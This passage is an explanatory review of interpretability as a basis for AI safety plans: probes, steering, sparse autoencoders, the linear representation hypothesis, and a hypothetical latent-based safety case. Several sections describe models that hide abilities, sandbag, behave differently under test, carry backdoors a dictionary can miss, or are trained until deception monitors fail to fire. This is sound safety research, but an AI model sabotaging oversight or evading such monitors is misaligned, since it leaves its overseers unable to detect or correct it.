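# Legible and stable internal representations as a premise of interpretability-based safety plans

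## Reading a model from its activations

Interpretability research studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's goals, which include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, altering their internal mechanisms, predicting how they will act in untested situations, and extracting knowledge that people lack. Several plans for making advanced AI safe depend on these goals. An auditor would search a model for a hidden aim, a monitor would raise an alarm at internal signs of deception, or a developer would argue from the internals that some danger is absent. Behavioural tests cannot show that a danger is absent because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they can only confirm that a capability is present.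 The plans all assume that people can read a model's concepts off its internal activity, and that a reading that is correct today will stay correct.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list for the word "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token.

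Neither part of a layer overwrites the list it receives. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the old one. After three layers, the list at a given position is therefore a plain sum:

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

Here h₀ is the embedding, a₁ to a₃ are the outputs of the three attention parts, and m₁ to m₃ are the outputs of the three MLPs. The equation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one piece of text. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can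 have tens of thousands in large ones, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

There is no reason to expect each entry in the residual stream to stand for one thing. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every weight matrix that interacts with it, and get a model with the same behaviour and quite different numbers. The individual units, or neurons, inside an MLP do have a special status, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, but they are still often hard to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers are therefore interested in combinations of entries.

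### Directions, probes and steering

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. Projecting an activation onto it means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, which gives one number. For example, the activation (2, 1) projected onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If the direction stands for "this text is in French", then 2.0 is the strength of the French reading. The activation (0, 2.5) also gives 2.0, because a projection ignores any part of the activation at right angles to the direction. With thousands of dimensions, it ignores almost everything, and the resulting number doesn't show whether the direction was the wrong one.

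A probe is a small classifier that learns to read one property from activations. A researcher collects texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, records the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to predict the label. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, so its weights are a direction. A flexible enough classifier can fit labels that have nothing to do with the model, so a high score alone is not enough. Barez and colleagues recommend a control that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones.

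Steering means adding a vector to the activations, or subtracting one, to change what the model does. Adding three times the direction above to (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), whose reading along that direction is 5.0. Subtracting twice the direction from (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is zero. The model then continues from the altered activation. A common way to obtain a steering vector is to average the activations over texts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not.

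To train a probe, a researcher must already know which concept to look for. Sharkey and colleagues call this the concept-based approach and contrast it with reverse engineering, which breaks a network into components and then tries to work out what each one does. Much recent reverse engineering has relied on the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature, which is a property that the model represents and uses, whether or not any tool has found it. The literature often fails to distinguish latents from features. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that "feature" means a direction in the input data in some work and a dictionary entry in other work, and that nothing guarantees that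 dictionary entries reflect the model's computation.

### Presence and use

A probe can succeed on information that the model never uses. The activation may contain information left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany the property. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information. They can remove it by subtracting the activation's component along the probe's direction, as in the step from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), and then compare the model's output with and without the change. In activation patching, they take the relevant component from the model's activation on a text that has the property, insert it while the model processes a text that lacks the property, and check whether the output changes.

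Both tests can mislead. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove that the information was unused, because the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer in another way. Removing information also rarely leaves everything else intact, so a change in behaviour may come from other damage.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses, in a setting where they knew the right answer in advance. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A sequence's depth is the number of brackets open at each point, which in this example is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A probe could read depth from the residual stream,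 with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true values on the harder versions of the task. Yet removing the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point.

Further interventions showed that the decoded directions take part in computing that same attention link, so it would go too far to conclude that the models ignored depth. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on retrieving one matching token, which may make such a sharp result more likely.

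A similar gap appears in a much larger model, on a property closer to safety. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model Google released in 2024, while it was instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. Deleting latents that appeared on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting latents found only on the probe list flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random latents flipped 1 per cent. The probe's own reading, however, changed most when the probe-only latents were deleted.

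The size of the gap is uncertain. When Tiwari and colleagues repeated the test over five random seeds, the figures were 10.5 per cent for shared latents and 5.9 per cent for probe-only ones. On statements held out from the ranking, they were 12.2 and 8.5 per cent. Shared latents had the larger effect in both cases, but probe-only latents also had some effect. Nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts, so the deletions did not make the model honest.

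Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the predicted count, even though probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes read the count well, but patching had no effect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, which limits the use of probes to show that a model lacks a dangerous aim.

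For some purposes, it is enough for information to be present in a model's activations. An alarm must correlate with the danger but need not detect the mechanism behind it. However, the only evidence for that correlation is the examples it was drawn from, and it can fail in new circumstances even if the behaviour the alarm was meant to catch has not changed.

### Where the premise came from

The idea that networks spread a concept over many units goes back to the 1980s. Sharkey and colleagues credit Geoffrey Hinton with suggesting in 1981, on theoretical grounds, that a network's representations need not line up with single neurons. In 1986, Hinton and others discussed how a concept can be distributed across units, and Hinton showed that networks can learn such representations by themselves.

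This left open whether the spread-out code had any simple geometry. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that it did, at least for vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word, excluding those three, is "queen". If the step from male to female is roughly the same vector whichever word it starts from, then gender has something like a direction.

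Olah and colleagues turned such observations into a research programme called "Circuits". Working on image networks, they proposed that features are the fundamental units of a network and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called these claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which proved badly wrong. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to transformers, using toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. By mid-2024, researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to language models with billions of parameters, and safety plans had begun to rely on the results.

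### Five claims

The premise of those plans combines five claims, and any of them can fail while others hold. For example, a dictionary might account for everything in a model but differ each time it is fitted, and a probe might find a real direction that later training changes.

Linearity is the claim that a model represents a concept as one direction in its activations, and that the projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. If this fails for deception, an auditor who relies on the projection may get the same number for an honest answer and a dishonest one. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the claim, in which all concepts are linear, from a weak version, in which only some are, and they regard linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Auditors need it to hold for the concepts they are checking for, such as deception,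 and success with sentiment or grammar does not establish that.

The sparsity claim is that only a few of a model's many features are active at a time. If it is false, an auditor who checks which features were active during a suspicious answer gets either thousands of features or a short list whose entries each blend several features. Sparse autoencoders produce short lists, but these are poor evidence for the claim because the training favours short lists whether or not the model's features are sparse.

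Coverage means that the features found account for nearly everything that affects behaviour. Without it, an inspection can miss a hidden aim represented in the part of the activations that the auditor's dictionary leaves out. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability research, identifies coverage as an assumption that researchers working with sparse autoencoders had relied on without formally stating it.

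If uniqueness holds, different runs of a method find the same features. Otherwise, two auditors who run the same method with different random seeds can get different sets of features from the same model, with no way to tell which set describes it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the field's failures to a similar problem, which is that the available evidence often fits several explanations equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem shows that recovered features are a model's unique and complete set of internal concepts. Agreement between runs would not establish that the features describe the model correctly, because the runs could share the method's bias.

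The last claim, stability, is that a readout fitted in one context, training stage or model stays valid in others. If an auditor relies on this claim and it is false, an alarm that worked before a round of training may fail to go off afterwards, because the concept now lies along another direction. Barez and colleagues report that the directions of some features can rotate during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. A readout can also fail when only the input changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites documented cases in which sparse-autoencoder features failed to carry over to data unlike the data they came from. The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues show the same weakness on a small scale. On sequences longer and deeper than those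 in training, the depth probe predicted the true values poorly, although the models still matched more than 99 per cent of distant brackets correctly.

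## What each safety plan needs from a model's internals

Safety plans depend on the five claims to very different degrees. An auditor looking for leads can use a faulty tool, because further tests will expose the false ones. A developer who wants to show that a model has no dangerous aim needs a tool that misses nothing, and may never find out if the tool missed something. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, makes a similar distinction: interpretability could help researchers discover a system's properties, but it would have to be thorough enough to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

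### One clue or every danger

Suppose a developer wants to capture 20 dangerous concepts in a model, and the method captures each one with independent probability 0.95. The chance of capturing all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An auditor, meanwhile, is looking for a hidden aim that has left 20 clues in the model, any one of which would give it away. The auditor's method is much worse and catches each clue with probability 0.1. The chance of catching at least one is

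1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The worse method succeeds more than twice as often because its task is much easier. To capture all 20 concepts 95 per cent of the time, the developer would need a probability of about 0.997 of capturing each one.

Both results assume that misses are independent, which is unlikely. A dictionary that fails to learn one rare concept will probably fail on other rare concepts for the same reason. Correlated misses help the developer and hurt the auditor. If misses always came together, the developer would capture all 20 concepts 95 per cent of the time, and the auditor would succeed only 10 per cent of the time. If the developer's misses never coincided, exactly one concept would be missing every time, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. With 95 per cent accuracy per concept, the developer's chance of a complete list could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent.

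Assuming independence also means assuming that misses happen by chance. If developers train a model against a detector, the training can make the detector miss exactly the concepts that matter. The calculation covers only 20 known concepts, so it leaves out any danger that nobody thought of.

The 36 per cent is the chance that the list is complete, but a developer may care more about the chance of catching a danger the model actually has. If the model has just one of the 20, the method captures it 95 per cent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a single miss would do.

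### Plans that look for one thing

Generating hypotheses for an audit requires the least from a model's internals. The audit team suspects that a model has some hidden fault and looks at its internals for ideas about what to test. A latent that activates on flattery, for instance, might prompt the team to check whether the model flatters users. The latent's label can be partly wrong and the dictionary can lack most of the model's features, because a false lead only wastes time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes such an exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). One team planted a fault in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

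Monitoring for one named concept, such as deception, requires more. If the monitor relies on a projection, the model must represent that concept linearly. The representation must also be stable, because developers fit the monitor before deployment and rely on it afterwards. The monitor can miss some steps and still be useful if the harm takes many steps. If it catches each step of a 50-step plan with independent probability 0.1, it will catch at least one 99.5 per cent of the time. It has only one chance to catch a model that can do its damage in a single act.

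Steering can also help make a test valid. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, so a developer could steer it to treat the test as real and see whether its behaviour changes. The steering has to change information that the model uses, and steering along a probe's direction may not do that. A failure is hard to notice because the model keeps behaving as it does in tests and the developer records a clean result.

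Some researchers hope to read a model's knowledge from its internals, including knowledge that its answers omit or contradict. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. The readout has to be right on questions that people cannot answer. A direction for "true" and a direction for "what most people believe" may separate the labelled examples equally well, but they give different results on questions that most people get wrong. The plan therefore needs uniqueness as well as linearity, because a method that finds one direction in one run and the other in the next is of little use. It also needs stability between the questions used for fitting and the questions of interest.

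### Plans that must miss nothing

A more ambitious plan, called enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and use the list to rule out a danger. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains that a complete list would let a developer make statements about everything the model computes, and so cover dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

They don't expect the list to show that a model has no feature for deception, because a model that represents the world will represent its unpleasant parts too, and it needs a concept of deception to summarise a detective story, for example. A more useful result would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, such as those that produce reports to the model's overseers. To show this, a developer needs a complete account of both the features and the connections between them. Some connections exist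 only because features overlap in the activations, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single answers to general reasoning about a model.

Enumerative safety with sparse dictionaries needs all five claims, because if any one failed, the list would be incomplete, ambiguous or out of date. Elhage and colleagues stress that a description must work for more than one narrow kind of text, because a safety claim must also hold on inputs unlike those the researchers studied.

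Amodei gives a rough idea of how far the field was from a complete list. Anthropic had found over 30 million features (dictionary entries) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model from 2024. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet contained a billion, Anthropic had found about 3 per cent of them. The billion is a guess, and nobody can measure the real number without a way to count the features a dictionary lacks.

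John Wentworth proposes to change a model's goal directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he assumes that a capable AI contains a general search process, which takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it, and that the AI has concepts close enough to human ones for people to find and use. Researchers would find the AI's concept of the goal they want, such as doing what the user intends, then find the search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. Training would no longer have to instil the right goal, which would remove the risk that a model learns a goal its developers didn't intend, though they would still have to choose the right one.

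Wentworth acknowledges several difficulties with the plan. The AI may have no single concept that matches the goal, in which case researchers would have to write the goal in terms of concepts it does have. They would probably need to retarget the search repeatedly during training to keep a misaligned AI from emerging before they intervene. The goal could also lose its intended meaning if the AI's concepts change as it learns, which is a failure of stability. He does not consider the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

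In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people worry about will contain such a search process. Exhaustive search is slow, so training favours shortcuts, and he expected many of these to suit only one goal. Wentworth replied that general methods can produce shortcuts for new goals. For example, the straight-line distance through a maze, ignoring the walls, can guide a search between any two points. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its rules for spotting winning moves and its table of solved endgames would be useless. On this view, the retargeted system would work but be much less capable than one trained for the new goal from the start.

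Shah also objects that retargeting gets nothing from a partial reading of the model, whereas many alignment schemes benefit even from weak interpretability tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for instance, one could point to a suspicious activation in the other, even if nobody could interpret the rest. Retargeting requires less coverage than enumerative safety because researchers can ignore most features, but they must know that no second goal is at work elsewhere in the model.

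The strictest plan is to prove a limit on what a model will do. Checking every input would prove it, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the model works to cover many inputs at once. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues used such arguments, which they called compact proofs, to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest number from a list.

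A proof also has to account for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained mechanism always gives the correct token a lead of 5 points over every other token. If the unexplained remainder can reduce that lead by at most 3 points, the model always answers correctly. But the remainder might consist of 200 small parts, each of which can reduce the lead by 0.1 points. Their effects may largely cancel in practice, but without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof has to allow for all of them reducing the lead at once. That would be a reduction of 20 points, so the proof can't show that the model answers correctly. Song and colleagues accept that current formal methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems.

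*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* is a proposal to tackle the remainder with renormalisation, a framework from physics. Physicists can predict the behaviour of many materials without tracking every atom, because they can show that the fine detail hardly affects the quantities they measure. The proposal's aim is a similar guarantee for neural networks. Let r be the part of an activation that a description keeps, d the part that it discards, and X a measure of some behaviour, such as how often the model deceives a user. The guarantee would be that

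|X(r + d) − X(r)| ≤ ε for every permitted d

where ε is a small number fixed in advance. Coverage then becomes a different requirement. Developers would not have to find every feature, as long as they could show that the ones they had not found could change the behaviour by no more than ε.

A dictionary can have a low average error and still miss a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. If a backdoor is active on one text in a million, and the activations on those texts are of ordinary size, a dictionary could omit it completely and lose only about a millionth of the total variation. The guarantee, which is still a goal, would have to cover that case. According to the proposal, rigorous versions are likely to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions, and a probabilistic limit is more achievable than a strict one. The proposal leaves open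 which tools from physics will carry over to neural networks.

### The plans side by side

The table lists the plans in order of how much legibility they require. The order is approximate because the last plan could work without any readable concepts if there were another way to bound the model's behaviour.

| Plan | Claims it needs | Error it tolerates | What it must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
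| Generating hypotheses in an audit | None across the whole model; a few correct readings are enough | High: other tests expose false leads | One useful clue |
| Monitoring for one named concept | Linearity for that concept; stability | Moderate: a long plan gives several chances to catch it, but false alarms add up | One thing, each time it matters |
| Steering to make a test valid | Linearity for a concept that the model uses; stability | Low: failed steering looks like a clean result | One thing that changes behaviour |
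| Reading out what a model knows | Linearity, uniqueness and stability for truth | Low: nobody can check the answers that matter most | One thing, told apart from its lookalikes |
| Listing all features to rule out a danger | All five | Very low: one missing feature can hide the danger | That nothing was missed |
| Finding a model's goal and replacing it | Linearity, uniqueness and stability for the new goal; coverage of anything else that could act as a goal | Very low: a slightly wrong goal can be disastrous in a powerful system | Two things exactly, and that no other goal remains |
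| Proving bounds on behaviour | Coverage, as a limit on the effect of whatever the explanation omits; the other claims may help to shorten the proof | None in the logic; a loose explanation gives a weak bound | That nothing omitted can matter |

### A safety case built on features

In practice, a developer would combine several of these plans. A 2024 Anthropic post illustrates this with three sketches of hypothetical safety cases for models at AI Safety Level 4, a risk category the company had not yet defined. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability. All of its evidence is imaginary, and it assumes favorable experimental results. The post concludes that none of the three sketches fully succeeds.

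The imagined developer has a model that may be capable of causing a catastrophe and of sabotaging attempts to check it. The model might harm the organisation that uses it, for example by slipping subtle flaws into software over many interactions. It might hide its abilities or motives until deployment, or undermine the monitoring of AI systems, including monitoring of itself. The developer claims that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or its oversight without setting off a monitor for certain latents, and that it cannot behave differently in tests and in deployment without getting caught.

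To build the monitor, the developer trains dictionaries on every layer of the model and lists human concepts related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that has not triggered any of the sabotage tests labels the dictionaries' latents. The developer selects the latents whose labels match the list, and any that activate when prompts or steering push the model towards misbehaviour. People then examine the selected latents and sort them into those of moderate concern, such as deception, and those of high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan.

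During deployment, the user gets a notice if a moderate-concern latent activates, and the session ends if a high-concern latent activates. If more than a handful of sessions end this way, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. False alarms must therefore be very rare. At a million conversations a day, even one false alarm per 100,000 conversations would end ten sessions on the first day. Anthropic acknowledges that a latent for harmful intent might also activate when the model writes about a villain such as Voldemort, and that the required set of rarely active latents may not exist.

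Steering supports the claim about hidden behaviour. The developer runs each test with two different opening texts, one describing an unmonitored conversation with a real person and the other describing a test. In both cases, the developer steers latents related to truth so that the model treats the opening text as true. If the model had been underperforming on purpose, its scores should be higher when it treats the conversation as real. In the sketch, its scores are no higher, and it also passes up every staged opportunity to misbehave. However, steering can produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, so the model may react to the strangeness of the situation instead of treating the text as true.

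The developer never uses the selected latents in training. Otherwise the model might learn to avoid activating them without changing its behaviour.

The rest of the sketch presents evidence that these measures work. It starts with three model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. In each of them, some latents of concern activate every time the model misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations. Switching those latents off also stops the misbehaviour, which is evidence that they help cause it. Still, three successes are weak evidence of how often the method works, because a method that caught only half of all misaligned models would pass three independent trials one time in eight. Anthropic adds that real misalignment might arise through mechanisms that the model organisms lack.

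How much work this check takes depends on whether latents are stable through post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. If latents keep their meaning, the developer can fit one dictionary before post-training and apply it to all three organisms. If they do not, the developer has to repeat the whole procedure for each organism, without using any knowledge of how researchers made it. Repeating the procedure takes more work but is safer, and it tests the method rather than a particular set of latents.

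The developer also tries to show that the dictionary has not missed an important feature. It runs experiments to estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor and how many a dictionary needs to learn a latent. If the numbers were 1,000 and 100, a random tenth of the data would contain about 100 examples of any such backdoor, so training the dictionary on a somewhat larger share should be enough. If 50 examples could plant a backdoor and the dictionary still needed 100, even the full data set could contain too few. The argument assumes that accidental misalignment needs at least as many examples as a deliberate backdoor. Anthropic considers missing features a hard problem and acknowledges that the numbers may not support the argument.

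Further experiments, in settings close to the real tests, check that the truth latents activate on the right statements and that steering them has the predicted effect. As a final check of the whole procedure, a team of attackers creates misaligned models and a team of defenders tries to catch them. The attackers know the defenders' method but not which latents they chose, and they have to explain how each fault could plausibly arise in training. In the sketch, the defenders win every round. It is unclear what a mixed result would mean. If the defenders lost once, improved their method and then won every later round, they might only have adapted to the kinds of model that the attackers know how to make.

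The sketch does not require the latents to be the model's real features, because the developer tests them only as detectors. Nor does it require a unique dictionary, since two dictionaries with different latents would both be acceptable if both passed the tests. The other claims are harder to avoid. Anthropic expects the method to work well only if a consistent set of directions or circuits explains most of the model's reasoning. The danger might also come from a combination of harmless-looking features, and the monitor would then have to watch circuits. And if the model's representations shift over a very long conversation, the model might reason strategically without activating any of the selected latents.

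### Goals for the field and decisions about models

Amodei hopes that interpretability will provide something like a brain scan for AI that has a high probability of revealing deception, power-seeking and many other faults. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. In 2025, Amodei himself bet that a dependable scan would arrive within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027.

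The 2027 goal is much easier to meet than enumerative safety because it requires finding only "most" problems. If a model had ten faults and a scan had an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each one, it would find more than half of them 97 per cent of the time and all ten only 11 per cent of the time. Other hopes in the essay require more. Amodei suggests that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and that better interpretability could help set limits on the range of possible errors.

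He compares the scan to a doctor's use of MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug and check progress with another scan. Here the treatment is further training, which may change the representations, and the second scan is informative only if the readouts still work afterward. This use of the scan is also in some tension with the safety case sketch, which requires keeping the latents out of training. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until the scan looks clean is selecting for clean scans, even if no training objective mentions them. This selection pushes the model in the same direction as training directly against the latents, though less strongly.

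Even an accurate reading of a model's internals does not help if the person who decides on deployment does not understand what it supports. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a safety case used to be good evidence that its authors understood the system. They think it is becoming weaker evidence because of time pressure and because AI tools can now produce arguments that look coherent without anyone understanding them. They propose directly assessing the decision-maker's understanding of the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of these, explain it, predict how the conclusion would change under new conditions, challenge it and revise it.

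This proposal gives a decision-maker a way to handle evidence from people who read a model's activations, though it does not require anyone to read them. The decision-maker keeps a register of what they do not understand and records whether the decision depends on each item. Someone relying on the 2024 sketch could leave the details of dictionary training to specialists and explain why that trust is justified. They could not do the same with missing features, on which the conclusion depends, if nobody had good evidence about them. Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to identify simplifications that are false but "true enough" for the purpose. The claim that concepts are directions is a natural candidate, and a safety case would then have to show that it is true enough for deception.

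Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They could not make a convincing case for deployment as first framed. They added controls to the imagined system and replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to invest in more controls and evidence. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has yet taken them.

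## Concepts as directions

Most of the safety plans need at least one concept to be represented linearly. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in 2022, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used it by December 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis, without testing it, as a reason to use probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders, and they often rely on results about a different layer or a different kind of concept.

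### Three meanings of "linear"

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims that are all called the linear representation hypothesis. In the readout sense, a linear probe can measure a concept from an activation. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. In the output-vector sense, a concept corresponds to a direction among the vectors a model stores for the words it can produce, so the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman".

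The three meet in the last step of a language model. At that point the model has an activation λ for the text so far and a stored vector γ(y) for each token y. It projects the activation onto each token's vector, written λ·γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). Park and colleagues define a concept by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For "king" and "queen", the log-odds are

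log P(queen) − log P(king) = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the output-vector sense holds, the difference in the last bracket is a positive multiple of one direction g, whichever pair of words it comes from. The log-odds are then a multiple of λ·g. A linear probe computes a dot product of this form, so the output-vector sense implies a readout.

Even in a perfectly linear model, the direction used to read a concept can differ from the direction needed to change it without side effects. Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0) and the direction for capital letters, from "king" to "King", is c = (0.6, 0.8). Adding g to the activation favours "queen", but it also favours "King", because g·c = 0.6. Adding s = (0.8, −0.6) instead still favours "queen", because s·g = 0.8, but does not affect capitalisation, because s·c = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

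Park and colleagues reconcile the readout and steering directions by changing how they measure angles. They replace the product a·b with aᵀMb, where the matrix M makes concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and capitalisation, count as perpendicular. Multiplying the readout direction by M then gives the steering direction. They can choose this measure because training does not fix the angles. Stretching all the token vectors along one axis and shrinking the activations to match would leave the predictions unchanged. It would keep parallel steps parallel but would not preserve right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

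Park and colleagues estimated M from the spread of the token vectors across the vocabulary and tested 27 concepts in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the concept's word pairs lined up with a direction estimated from its other pairs much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. When the researchers added the gender vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

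The evidence that M captures meaning is weaker. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges it by arguing that the rescaling makes almost any two vectors nearly perpendicular. That objection does not affect the finding about parallel word pairs.

A bigger problem for safety is that the account needs pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. A follow-up by Park et al., *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to concepts without natural opposites, such as whether the output is about an animal. But the theory still covers only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. According to Lee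 and colleagues, nobody has explained why.

### Some features or all of them

According to Lee and colleagues, Lewis Smith distinguished in 2024 between the weak form of the hypothesis (some features are directions) and the strong form (all features are directions). Under a looser version of the strong form, nearly all features are directions.

A successful probe or steering vector supports the weak form, but only for the concept in question. No number of such successes establishes the strong form, partly because a tool that searches only for directions will miss any other kind of feature. Counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, show that not all features are directions, but nearly all of them still could be. Testing that would require a count that includes features no tool has found.

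The strong form also assumes that a model represents whatever governs its behaviour. A model might mislead people through many small habits without computing any quantity that represents deception. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit, and a complete list of features would not include it.

Lee and colleagues note that the weak form has the opposite fault: nobody can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". They propose that each claim name a model, a layer, a feature, a set of texts and a tolerated error. Whether a claim holds can depend on the feature chosen. In a small model trained on games of Othello, linear probes that distinguished black discs from white ones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99 per cent in the fourth layer. The model encoded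 the board linearly, but by whose disc was on each square rather than by the disc's colour.

Whether a model represents a concept as a direction may also depend on how often the concept appears in the training data. According to Lee and colleagues, Jack Merullo and others found linear structure for pairs that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. If this pattern is general, auditors have the least reason to expect directions for concepts that training texts rarely mention.

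Enumerative safety depends on the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but a deception monitor only requires that deception be represented linearly at one layer of one model, on the texts the monitor will be used on.

### Why training might produce directions

Attention and MLP layers both begin by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix, and each row of the matrix computes a projection. A later layer can therefore read a concept stored along a direction in one step, whereas a more complicated encoding would take extra computation to decode. Training might favour directions for this reason, although Lee and colleagues call this explanation largely speculative.

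Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical argument for a simplified model of language. In it, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. Suppose the trained model gives the same odds of female over male in every text that leaves gender open. Then for every such text, with activation λ,

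λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

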